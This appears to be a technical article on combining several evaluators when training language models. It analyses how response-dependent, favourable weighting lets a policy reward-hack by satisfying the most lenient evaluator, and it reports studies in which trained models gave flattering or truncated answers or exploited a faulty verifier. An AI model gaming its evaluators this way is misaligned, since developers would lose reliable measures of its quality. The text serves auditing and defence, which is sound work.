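# Risks of letting each sample choose which evaluator counts most

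## Several evaluators, one model in training

Developers commonly finish training a language model by having it answer prompts and scoring the answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Every scoring method misses some problems, so many training runs use several methods and combine their scores into a single number, with weights that set how much each score counts. Some recent designs set the weights separately for each sample (one prompt and one response), and some of these compute the weights from the response itself. This creates a particular risk that the model will learn to produce responses that score well on whichever method is easiest to satisfy.

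### The policy and its evaluators

The model in training is called the *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that takes the current state and returns a probability for each possible action. For a language model, the state is the prompt and, in the simplest setup, the action is the whole response. Training changes how likely the policy is to produce each response to a given prompt.

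An *evaluator* is anything that scores a response during training. The oldest type in common use is the *reward model*. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a network to give the preferred response the higher score. The probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is usually modeled as $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary because this probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

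A *language-model judge* is a language model given written instructions for grading, often including a rubric, which is a list of criteria specific to the prompt. Developers can use an off-the-shelf model, though some train judges specially. Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on benchmarks that test reward models.

A *verifier* is a program that accepts or rejects a response. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to sum all primes below 20. The verifier extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 or 0. For code, a verifier runs the response against unit tests, sometimes with partial credit for passing some of them. Verifiers are precise about what they check but miss everything else. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a test suite covers only a subset of what a program specification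 requires.

### How a score changes the policy

Two training methods recur in work on multiple evaluators. The first is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. One update runs like this:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, often eight or more.
2. The evaluator scores each response.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
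4. The parameter update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model, and a cap on the size of each step, keep the changes moderate.

If a verifier accepts one response in a group of four, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The accepted response gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. If the verifier also wrongly accepts a second response, both accepted responses get an advantage of 1 and the two rejected ones get −1. The policy becomes more likely to repeat the bad response, and the good response's advantage falls by about two fifths. One scoring error changes the training signal for the whole group. If all four responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the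 group contributes no reward signal.

The second method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), works from pairs labelled better and worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented it as a way to train on preferences with a simple classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning. People can supply the labels, but an evaluator can too. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, let the policy write several responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and drew ten pairs per prompt in which the higher-scoring response counted as the better one. For a better response $y^+$ and a worse response $y^-$, the loss is

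$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen earlier copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near that copy. The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. (In practice both can lose probability, Lambert notes, with the worse response losing more.) The size of the score gap plays no part in this standard form. A pair scored 0.51 and 0.50 trains the policy exactly as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 does, so an evaluator's error does harm when it puts a pair in the wrong order.

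### Reward hacking

Neither method distinguishes deserved scores from undeserved ones. This allows *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting an evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better. The policy does not need to represent these errors as errors. It is enough that an evaluator occasionally gives some responses mistakenly high scores and the update makes those responses more frequent.

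Training also tends to make the errors worse. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while the policy's responses keep moving away from the text in that set. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with nearly identical accuracy on familiar data gave very different scores once a policy had trained against one of them. In their experiments, policies wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual consistency and too wordy when rewarded for summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

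Wahi gives a clear example from a production system, although the optimisation there changed a prompt, not the model's weights. One edit to the prompt led the system to adopt a judge's favoured vocabulary. The pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at its actual task of identifying defects did not change.

Other cases are harder to interpret. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with various judges. Under one judge, 97% of the trained model's responses reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with about 4% before training. With that limit in force, the model scored 0.208 on a health benchmark, down from 0.266 before training. When the benchmark allowed long responses, training with any of the judges improved the model's score. The responses therefore grew longer partly because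 of the judge's preferences, but some of the added text was probably useful. Establishing reward hacking requires a measure of quality that the training did not optimise, because longer responses or higher rewards are not sufficient evidence on their own.

### Why use several evaluators

One reason is that evaluators are good at different things. Creativity matters in judging a story and correctness in judging a proof, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that developers often cannot know in advance how well a reward model built for one task will work on another. Liu and colleagues found that training with five different judges, all applying identical rubrics, produced models that scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the health benchmark, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The spread of about four points among the trained models is as large as the gap between the worst of them and the untrained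 model. No judge was best on all the benchmark's themes.

Combining evaluators can also cancel their errors. If one reward model mistakenly gives an off-topic response a high score and four others do not, taking the average or median reduces the effect of the mistake. This depends on the evaluators failing on different responses. Averaging does not remove a *shared error*, a mistake that several evaluators make on the same responses, and Eisenstein and colleagues found hacks of this sort in every ensemble they built. Plain averaging can also make the combined score worse than the strong evaluator's own score when the other evaluator is weak, which is one reason smarter weighting is appealing.

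The remaining reason is to save memory and training time, which favours using one evaluator at a time. Most reward models and judges are large language models, so running four of them on every response means holding four large models in memory. A *router*, which chooses one evaluator for each sample or batch, avoids this. With the router in *LASeR*, training took about half as long as it did when every reward model scored the responses, and about a third as long as a baseline that worked through the reward models in sequence.

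### The combined reward

GRPO needs one number per response, and DPO needs one ordering per pair, so the scores have to be merged. In the usual form, the *combined reward* is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r_k(x,y)$ the score from evaluator $k$, and $w_k$ that evaluator's weight. We assume the weights are never negative and add up to 1. A router fits the same formula, with weight 1 on the chosen evaluator and 0 on the others.

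The weights mean little unless the scores share a scale. *reward-lens* (2026) compared two public reward models on pairs of better and worse responses. The typical gap between the two responses was 4 to 10 units in one model and 0.02 to 0.10 in the other. With equal weights on the raw scores, the second model would barely affect the combined score. Someone auditing a run should check how the scores were normalised before interpreting the weights.

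### What a weight can depend on

With fixed weights, developers choose how much each evaluator counts before training and don't change it, so individual samples have no effect on the weighting. The simplest version is an equal-weight sum, which served as a baseline in the experiments of *SAW* (2026).

**The stage of training.** Here $w_k$ changes from step to step but is the same for every sample within a step. *SAW* recomputes the weights from the statistics of each batch. *JudgePanel* (2026) sets a target for each reward and gives more weight to rewards whose batch average falls further below the target. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses gradients to raise the weight of an objective that the model has not yet learned well and whose improvement would help the others. The policy's responses affect all these quantities, but any single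 response changes a batch average only a little.

*Prompt-only weights*, $w_k(x)$, depend only on the prompt and are fixed before the response exists. A mathematics question might put most of the weight on a correctness score, and a request for a poem might put it on style. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a reward model called ArmoRM that works this way inside a single network. It scores each response on 19 objectives, and a small additional network, the gating layer, sets their weights from the prompt.

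When an evaluator's weight depends on the response $y$ as well as the prompt $x$, written $w_k(x,y)$, two responses to the same prompt can be scored by different mixtures of evaluators. *EmoReward* (2026), a method for training video generators to convey emotion, computes its weights from the prompt, the generated video and the training step. One of its factors controls how much evidence from faces counts. Liu and colleagues weight each judge by its confidence in its rating of the response, which they derive from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5.

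Published surveys can obscure the case where weights depend on the response. *Focal Reward* (2026) groups earlier methods for changing weights into those that follow the context or prompt and those that follow the state of the optimisation. A real system's weights may also depend on several things at once, as they do in *EmoReward*. For an audit, any weight that uses the response counts as response-dependent, whatever else it uses.

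GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group. When the evaluators' weights are constant, or depend only on the training stage or the prompt, the same combined scoring rule applies to every response in a group, so their rewards are comparable. If a reward model adds the same arbitrary amount to every score for a prompt, that amount cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average. When the weights depend on the response, the amount may not cancel, because it is weighted differently in each response's reward. A response can then score above the average because of which evaluator got the most weight, even if no evaluator ranked it above the others.

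Letting an evaluator's weight depend on the response becomes a problem under *favourable weighting*, which is any rule that gives an evaluator more weight on a sample when it scores that sample well. The extreme version counts only the highest score, like letting a student see the marks several examiners gave a paper and choose which one stands. Dependence on the response is not harmful in itself. A confidence weight, for example, does not have to favour high scores, because a judge can be as confident in a rating of 1 as in a rating of 5.

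When the weights depend on the response, the policy partly controls which evaluator counts most, because it produces the response. Under favourable weighting, training can then reward the policy for getting a high score from whichever evaluator gives high scores most easily, whether or not its responses improve.

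## Working out what the weights respond to

A weighting rule's name is a poor guide to whether the rule is favourable, because "adaptive", "dynamic" and "softmax-based" can each describe both favourable and unfavourable rules. A short test on the formula or the code is more reliable. The test is to raise evaluator $k$'s score, $r_k$, for one response while keeping all other inputs fixed. If the evaluator's weight, $w_k$, rises, the rule is favourable. For a smooth formula, this means checking whether the derivative $\partial w_k/\partial r_k$ is positive.

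### Applying the test

Fixed weights do not change with the scores, so their derivative with respect to any score is zero. The same is true of weights that depend only on the prompt, such as those from ArmoRM's gating layer. In multi-turn training, however, the prompt for the third reply contains the policy's first two replies. If a gating layer uses that text, the policy's earlier replies can influence later weights. An auditor should check which text goes into the gating layer.

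The maximum puts weight 1 on the highest score and 0 on the rest. When an evaluator's score rises past the current highest, its weight jumps from 0 to 1, so the rule is favourable. The minimum does the opposite, giving an evaluator weight 1 only while its score is the lowest and 0 once its score passes the next one up.

Some code returns a combined reward $R$ without computing any weights. The derivative $\partial R/\partial r_k$ then serves as evaluator $k$'s effective weight, and the combination is favourable if this weight rises with $r_k$. For example, the smooth maximum for $K$ evaluators, $\tau \log\big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{r_k/\tau}\big)$, where $\tau$ is a positive constant, is favourable because its effective weights are proportional to $e^{r_k/\tau}$.

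Training code also contains normalisation, caps and fallbacks that a published formula may leave out, so it is safer to run the test on the code itself. The test involves taking logged scores for a few hundred responses, adding a small amount to one score, rerunning the weighting function and recording how the weights change. Larger changes to the score are worth trying too, because a small one can miss a switch or a cap.

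Missing scores should be checked separately because dropping a criterion raises the weights of the others. *RuACT* (2026), a method for training on rubrics, includes a comparison rule that averages over only the criteria with valid verdicts. Suppose a response meets three of four equally weighted criteria, which earns it 0.75. If the judge returns no usable verdict on the criterion it fails, the other three weights rise from a quarter to a third and the response earns 1.0. A policy could learn to write text that the judge fails to grade on the points where the text is weak.

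The test is harder to apply when an evaluator's score and weight come from the same output. With the confidence weights that Liu and colleagues used, the rating cannot change while everything else stays fixed. Whether confidence tends to rise with the rating therefore depends on how the judge behaves on real responses, and cannot be worked out from the formula.

### The exponential rule

A natural way to soften the maximum is to make each weight proportional to the exponential of the score:

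$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}, \qquad R = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

The constant $\tau$, often called the temperature, controls how strongly the weights follow the scores. As $r_k$ rises, evaluator $k$'s own weight changes at the rate $\partial w_k/\partial r_k = w_k(1-w_k)/\tau$. This is positive whenever there are at least two evaluators, so the rule is favourable at every positive $\tau$. The extra weight comes from the other evaluators, whose weights change at the rate $\partial w_j/\partial r_k = -w_j w_k/\tau$.

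The effect on the combined reward follows from the product rule:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_k} = w_k + \sum_j r_j \frac{\partial w_j}{\partial r_k} = w_k + \frac{w_k r_k - w_k\sum_j w_j r_j}{\tau} = w_k\left[1 + \frac{r_k - R}{\tau}\right]$$

With fixed weights, the brackets would contain only the 1. The second term comes from the shift in weight. It strengthens the incentive to raise a score that is above $R$ and weakens the incentive to raise one that is below. The derivatives across all the evaluators add up to 1, so any extra incentive to raise the high scores reduces the incentive to raise the low ones.

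If $r_k$ is below $R - \tau$, the derivative is negative, so a better score from that evaluator lowers the combined reward. Increasing $r_k$ shifts weight away from evaluators that gave higher scores, which lowers the combined reward by more than the increase itself adds. With two evaluators, this applies to the lower-scoring one whenever their scores differ by more than about $1.28\tau$.

As $\tau$ approaches zero, almost all the weight goes to the highest score and the rule becomes the maximum. As $\tau$ grows, the weights even out and the rule becomes the mean. Whether a given $\tau$ counts as small depends on the scale of the scores, which differed widely between the two public reward models that *reward-lens* compared. At $\tau = 1$, a typical gap of 4 units in the first model multiplies an evaluator's exponential term by about 55, while a gap of 0.10 in the second multiplies it by about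 1.1, so the rule is close to the maximum for scores like the first model's and close to the mean for scores like the second's.

### A flattering response and an honest one

Suppose two evaluators score two responses to the same prompt. A flattering response gets 0.9 from the first evaluator and 0.2 from the second, and is truly worth 0.2. An honest response gets 0.7 from both and is truly worth 0.7. The combined rewards are:

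| Rule | Flattering | Honest | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | Honest |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.70 | Honest |
| Exponential, $\tau = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.70 | Honest |
| Exponential, $\tau = 0.25$ | 0.86 | 0.70 | Flattering |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.70 | Flattering |

The flattering response's reward is $0.2 + 0.7w$, where $w$ is the first evaluator's weight. This exceeds 0.7 when $w$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Under the exponential rule, the first evaluator's weight is $e^{0.7/\tau}$ times the second's. The preference therefore switches at a $\tau$ of about 0.76, where $e^{0.7/\tau} = 2.5$.

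A small change in $\tau$ can reverse the direction of training. At $\tau = 0.75$, the flattering response scores only 0.002 higher than the honest one. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group with two responses of each sort, the flattering ones get an advantage of 1 and the honest ones get −1. Using the maximum score would give the same advantages. DPO would treat the flattering response as the preferred one in the pair. At $\tau = 0.80$, both methods would train the policy towards the honest response.

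The flattering response can also win under fixed weights, if the first evaluator's weight is more than 0.71. But a response that flatters the second evaluator instead, scoring (0.2, 0.9), earns only 0.34 with fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Under the exponential rule at $\tau = 0.25$, it earns 0.86, the same as the first flattering response. To exploit fixed weights, the policy therefore has to find the errors of an evaluator that already has a large weight, whereas under favourable weighting it can exploit any evaluator's errors.

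At $\tau = 0.25$, the negative derivative also means that improving the flattering response can lower its reward. If the second evaluator's score rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the first score stays the same, the combined reward falls from 0.86 to 0.85. The reward keeps falling until the second score reaches about 0.58, and returns to its starting level only at about 0.80. Training would therefore discourage most partial repairs of a flattering response.

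### Treating the weights as constants

A developer who notices this may try to remove the incentive by treating the weights as constants in the code, using an operation usually called *detach* or *stop-gradient*. In policy-gradient training, including GRPO, this changes nothing. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write the GRPO objective, without its clipping and penalty terms, as

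$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\, A_i$$

where $n$ is the group size, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses and $\theta$ stands for the parameters in training. These parameters appear only in the probability $\pi_\theta$. The advantage $A_i$ is a number that the code works out from the rewards before the update, and it is the same number whether or not the weights were detached. The algorithm never computes $\partial R/\partial r_k$. It compares the responses it has sampled and makes the higher-reward ones more likely, which is enough for the policy to learn that flattery pays.

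Detaching the weights does matter when training differentiates through the evaluators, as it does in some methods for image generators. It then removes the second term from the derivative, so no evaluator's contribution is negative. The gradient still pushes each evaluator's score up in proportion to its weight, and so pushes hardest on the score that is already highest. To remove the incentive, a developer has to use the same weights for all the responses being compared.

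### Fixed weights and the easier evaluator

Another benefit of using the same weights for all responses to a prompt is that existing error bounds apply. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds how far the combined score overstates quality when a generator picks the best-scoring of several candidates. The result covers any weights that are fixed for a given prompt, including the mean and prompt-only gating, but not weights that vary between candidates.

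Reward hacking is still possible when the derivative is zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why in a medical setting. Under a fixed sum, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may earn the same reward as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy cannot do reliably, while the reminder is easy to produce, so maximising reward does not push the policy towards the decision.

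Li and Woo's group turned a similar argument into a theorem. In their model, two evaluators each return 0 or 1: a primary one, such as a correctness check, and an auxiliary one, such as a check that the response is short. One behaviour always satisfies the auxiliary evaluator and satisfies the primary one with probability $\eta$. Another, aimed at the primary evaluator, satisfies both with probability $\eta$, and when it does not, it still satisfies the primary one with probability $\rho$. The group proved that an idealised version of GRPO always converges on the first behaviour if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1 and the rule for turning scores into a reward treats the evaluators alike, never gives a lower reward for a higher score, and rewards one success more than none.

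The mean meets these conditions, and so do the maximum and the exponential rule when scores are 0 or 1. They differ in how much reward they give. The auxiliary behaviour's lead in expected reward is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ times the reward for satisfying only one evaluator. That reward is 0.5 under the mean and 1 under the maximum, so the maximum doubles the lead. The maximum also gives no extra reward for satisfying both evaluators, whereas the mean doubles the reward.

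The experiments support the theorem for the plain sum. Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-4B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. It learned to give bare answers of about nine tokens. It solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63.4% after training on correctness alone. Their main comparison did not include the maximum. Training with the minimum, which counts only the least favourable reward, also collapsed in three of the four mathematics settings they tested.

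Giving the easier evaluator a small fixed weight is not a dependable fix either, because on hard prompts the nominal weights are a poor guide to which evaluator drives the training. Suppose correctness has weight 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and a group of four contains no correct responses and one short one. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the short response gets an advantage of about 1.73, the same as if brevity had full weight. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, the auxiliary reward went to any negative answer. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time, although the 4-billion-parameter model did not.

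*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also shows how to measure such incentives before training. Its experiment altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate trained policies, then recorded how the reward changed. Paraphrasing moved the reward by only about one point. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward substantially, while naming just the general topic did not raise it. An auditor can test a weighting rule the same way, logging the weights alongside the reward to see whether an edit raised the reward through a higher score, a shift in weight or both.

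### Rules that move weight towards lagging objectives

Several rules published in 2026 move weight away from rewards that the policy has already learned to earn. These rules apply the same weights to every response in a batch, so a response cannot determine which evaluator counts most for it. The rules can still direct training towards the wrong reward.

*SAW* uses each reward's coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean. A reward's weight is its share of the total CV. In a batch of $N$ responses with mean $\mu$, raising response $i$'s score changes the CV by

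$$\frac{\partial\, \text{CV}}{\partial r_i} = \frac{z_i - \text{CV}}{N\mu}$$

where $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the response's score exceeds the mean. A higher score therefore raises the reward's weight only if the response already stands out by more than the CV, and the effect shrinks as the batch grows.

For a pass/fail reward that a fraction $p$ of responses earn, the CV is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so the weight falls as passes become more common. If 1% of responses earn one reward and 50% earn another, SAW gives the rarer one about 91% of the total weight. This helps when the rare passes are real successes. If they are evaluator errors, SAW puts most of the weight on them just as the policy begins to exploit them, and the weight declines only as the exploit spreads, after the policy has learned it.

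SAW also does not account for which reward matters more unless developers add priority weights. In its tool-calling experiment, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and SAW shifted weight to the reward for correct formatting. Accuracy was still higher than under GRPO with equal weights, at 33.53% versus 32.55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 36.35% versus 36.27% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The CV requires a positive mean, so SAW adds a constant to rewards that can be negative. The constant lowers the CV, so a reward's weight depends partly on the arbitrary starting point of its scale.

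*AdaReward*, the weighting method in *JudgePanel*, adjusts each reward's weight using $\delta$, the reward's target minus its batch average. Every five steps, it multiplies the weight by $1 + 0.5\delta$ if the average is below the target, or by $1 + 0.1\delta$ if it is above. It applies a cap and a floor to the result, then moves the actual weight 70% of the way there. A higher score on any response lowers $\delta$ and therefore the next weight, so the rule is not favourable. When the developers trained a judge with it on four rule-based rewards, accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench was 87.54%, compared with 84.98% for fixed weights.

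The risk with AdaReward comes from targets the policy cannot reach. If the reward for a correct verdict stayed 0.4 below its target, its weight would climb from 5 to about 9.5 in 25 steps, close to the cap of 10. This would happen whether the task was hard or the evaluator was rejecting good responses. Weights also fall much more slowly than they rise. Even if every verdict were correct, the average reward would be only 0.05 above the target, and each update would lower the weight by about 0.35%.

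Saturation-aware reweighting, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, introduced, reduces a reward's weight as its batch average nears the top of its range. The method normalises each reward separately within the group, then multiplies the result by

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

where $w_k$ is the developer's chosen weight, $s_k$ is the batch average as a fraction of the reward's range and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Any increase in a score raises $s_k$ and lowers the weight.

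This can reverse the training signal for a response. For example, with equal chosen weights and a plain sum, training reinforces a response whose normalised advantage is 1.5 on formatting and −0.5 on correctness. But if the policy already earns 90% of the available formatting reward and only 40% of the correctness reward, the reweighted sum turns negative once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.61. An evaluator that gives nearly everything a high score loses influence in this way, but a lenient evaluator whose errors the policy has barely begun to exploit keeps most of its weight, because its average score is still low.

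In one comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for correctness and shorter answers. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 49.9% with saturation-aware reweighting, 47.4% with SAW and 42.6% with fixed weights on the separately normalised rewards. The untrained model scored 47.8%, but its answers were more than twice as long as those under either reweighting rule. With fixed weights, the policy traded accuracy for a length reward that was easier to earn.

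Wang and colleagues also tested evaluator errors by setting the length reward to zero on about 30% of responses, chosen without regard to quality. Such errors make the model appear to have mastered a reward less than it has. If the reward's true average were 0.9, the measured average would fall to 0.63, and at $\gamma = 0.75$ its weight would rise about 2.7 times. Even so, correctness fell by only 2.1 points at that setting and by 2.3 with SAW, compared with 5.9 for fixed weights. A rule based on reward variance lost 10.2 points, roughly everything the model had gained from training. Each figure comes from a single run, and the experiment covered only wrongly low scores. Wrongly high scores would reduce the evaluator's weight under saturation-aware reweighting, but the policy could also learn to exploit them.

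Smaller samples give each response more influence over the weights. The RuACT comparison rule computes its weights from one group, multiplying each criterion's weight by $1 + 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the group that meets the criterion. In a group of eight, the first response to meet a criterion raises the multiplier from 1 to about 1.22. Further responses that meet the criterion raise the multiplier until half the group meets it, and lower it after that. The damage is limited because the multiplier never exceeds 1.5 and is the same for the whole group.

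A batch-level rule could also be favourable throughout, for example if an evaluator's weight rose with its average score. A lenient evaluator would then gain weight as the policy learned to satisfy it, and the extra weight would speed up that learning. An auditor should therefore run the derivative test on batch averages as well as single scores.

### How common favourable rules are

Few published training methods appear to weight each evaluator by its own score on the same response. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from a limited set of papers, and companies may use such rules without publishing them.

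Image and video generation uses many evaluators at once, but the documented rules for combining them are mostly simple. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes normalising four rewards separately and giving each a weight of 1. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) also weights its rewards equally, after dividing one of them by 26 to match the scale of the others. In *ReCAST* (2026), a reward's weight varies over the steps that turn noise into an image, depending on how well the reward distinguishes samples at each step, not on the score of a particular image.

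Some methods don't let a sample favour one evaluator over another, even though their titles or weights may suggest it. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) has a maximum in its title, but it standardises the results for each reward separately and adds them up. In *HARGO*, Li and Tian (2027) set how much each response counts in the update, using the size of its advantage and a reference model's confidence in the text. These weights can't favour one evaluator over another because there is only one reward function.

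The closest published example is *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which trains models to fill in missing parts of images. It tests two versions that weight the reward models unequally, one of which passes the weights through a softmax, the function used in the exponential rule. Both did better than the unweighted version when GPT-4 judged the results, but the paper warns that such weighting "may further exacerbate reward hacking". Each reward model appears to have the same weight for every image, whatever its score, so the weights would count as fixed under the derivative test. Passing the per-image scores through the same softmax would produce the exponential rule, and the code for the two versions could differ by a single variable.

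## Checking weights set by a router or by a judge's confidence

Some weighting rules never take the evaluators' scores as input. A router may choose an evaluator based on the prompt and recent training progress, and a confidence rule weights each judge by its confidence. Such a router passes the derivative test, because raising one score on a response does not change which evaluator the router picked for it. The policy can still affect the weights if its training loss, internal representations or responses feed into them. An auditor has to trace each input back to the policy and work out what the policy would gain by changing it.

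### How LASeR chooses a reward model

The router in *LASeR* is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options in light of some information about the situation and learns only from the option it picked. In the main experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the options were four reward models of 7 billion parameters each. One training step runs like this:

1. The policy processes a batch of 16 prompts. The router takes the policy's internal vector for the last token of each prompt and averages the vectors into one context vector, $c$.
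2. An algorithm called LinUCB computes $c^\top\hat\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1}c}$ for each reward model $k$ and picks the highest. The first term predicts how useful the reward model will be. The second term is a bonus for trying it in situations where the router has little experience of it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.
3. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt, and the chosen reward model's scores decide which response counts as better in each training pair.
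4. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO. For reasoning tasks, Nguyen and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which falls as the better response becomes more probable.
5. The router receives the negative of the training loss as its own reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1 by comparison with earlier losses. It updates $\hat\theta_k$ and $A_k$ for the chosen reward model only.

This design blocks the simplest exploit, in which a response gains an advantage by attracting a lenient evaluator. The router chooses an evaluator before the policy writes anything, and that evaluator scores every response in the batch. DPO also ignores the size of the scores, so an evaluator that scores everything highly has no advantage. The policy can influence only the router's later choices, through its loss.

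### What a low loss measures

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a low loss indicates an informative evaluator, because the policy can learn a consistent ranking and separate better responses from worse ones by a wide margin, while erratic rankings leave the loss high. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) provides related evidence from a comparison of ways to build preference pairs from 200 responses per prompt. Pairs with one response two standard deviations above the mean reward-model score and the other two below usually trained better policies than pairs with a small gap. However, that result concerns gaps in the reward model's scores, and the router's reward depends on gaps in the policy's probabilities.

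The DPO formula shows why the difference matters. Let $m$ be the policy's margin for response $a$ over response $b$, meaning the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss when $a$ counts as the better response. An evaluator that prefers $a$ produces a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and one that prefers $b$ produces $\log(1+e^{m})$. The second loss minus the first is exactly $m$, regardless of which response is actually better. For example, if the policy favours $a$ with a margin of 2, an evaluator that agrees produces a loss of 0.13 and one that disagrees produces 2.13.

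For a given pair and policy state, the evaluator with the lower DPO loss is the one that agrees with the policy. If the code computes the loss after the update, the loss also reflects how far one training step moved the policy towards the evaluator's ranking. An auditor should check whether the router receives the loss from before or after the update.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) makes a similar point about selecting training data. A pair may have a large margin because it resembles text the policy has already trained on, in which case a low loss reflects familiarity.

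LASeR limits this effect by using the model from the previous iteration as the DPO reference. The policy and the reference are identical at the start of each iteration, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69, whichever response the evaluator ranks higher. Margins then build up within the iteration. The extra term for reasoning tasks does not reset in this way. It is lowest when the evaluator ranks higher the responses to which the policy already assigns high probability, so it rewards agreement with the policy from the first batch.

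If one evaluator always prefers the longer response and another judges proofs correctly, the policy can learn to favour length within a few batches but may take much longer to learn to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. The length evaluator's loss will then fall sooner, and the router will choose it more often. A loss-based reward can penalise unpredictable evaluators, but it can't distinguish an evaluator that is predictably wrong from one that is predictably right.

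### Results for LASeR

With Llama-3-8B as the policy, LASeR scored an average of 76.32% on three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 73.65% for averaging the four reward models' scores and 74.87% for using the single reward model with the best leaderboard score. Over five repeats, the standard deviation of LASeR's score on each benchmark was below 0.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. Part of the lead may not come from what the router learned, because picking a reward model at random for each batch gave 74.74%, 1.1 points above averaging, though those runs trained for 25 iterations and LASeR's for 10.

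The router's choices also looked sensible. On mathematical prompts from real users, it picked the Qwen reward model about half the time. Qwen was stronger at reasoning than two of the other three reward models on a public benchmark. On creative prompts, the router picked two reward models with better chat scores about 20% more often than it picked Qwen.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried rewarding the router with answer accuracy, using the correctness of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Average accuracy fell to 73.87%. This is only weak evidence for the loss as a signal, because the accuracy reward did worse than random selection too. This reward is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong, so many pairs would have given the router no signal.

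One robustness experiment added Gaussian noise to the reward models' scores during training on mathematics problems. At a noise level of 0.3, LASeR lost 0.55 points of accuracy, while a baseline that cycled through the reward models in a set order lost 1.6. Random noise makes rankings inconsistent, which raises the loss, so this experiment tests the one kind of error that the router's reward is well suited to catching. A second experiment replaced the reward models with automatic metrics of reasoning quality and added metrics known to correlate poorly with human labels. LASeR lost 0.13 points and the sequential baseline lost 2.15. Irrelevant metrics are a harder test than random noise, but the policy still cannot exploit them for steadily higher scores.

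*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how different a systematic error can be. It used GRPO with a single faulty verifier and a starting policy that already exploited the fault. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeats followed the same pattern. The experiments had no router, but such a verifier would give consistent verdicts that the policy could easily learn to satisfy, and training a router on the loss would do little to steer it away from that verifier.

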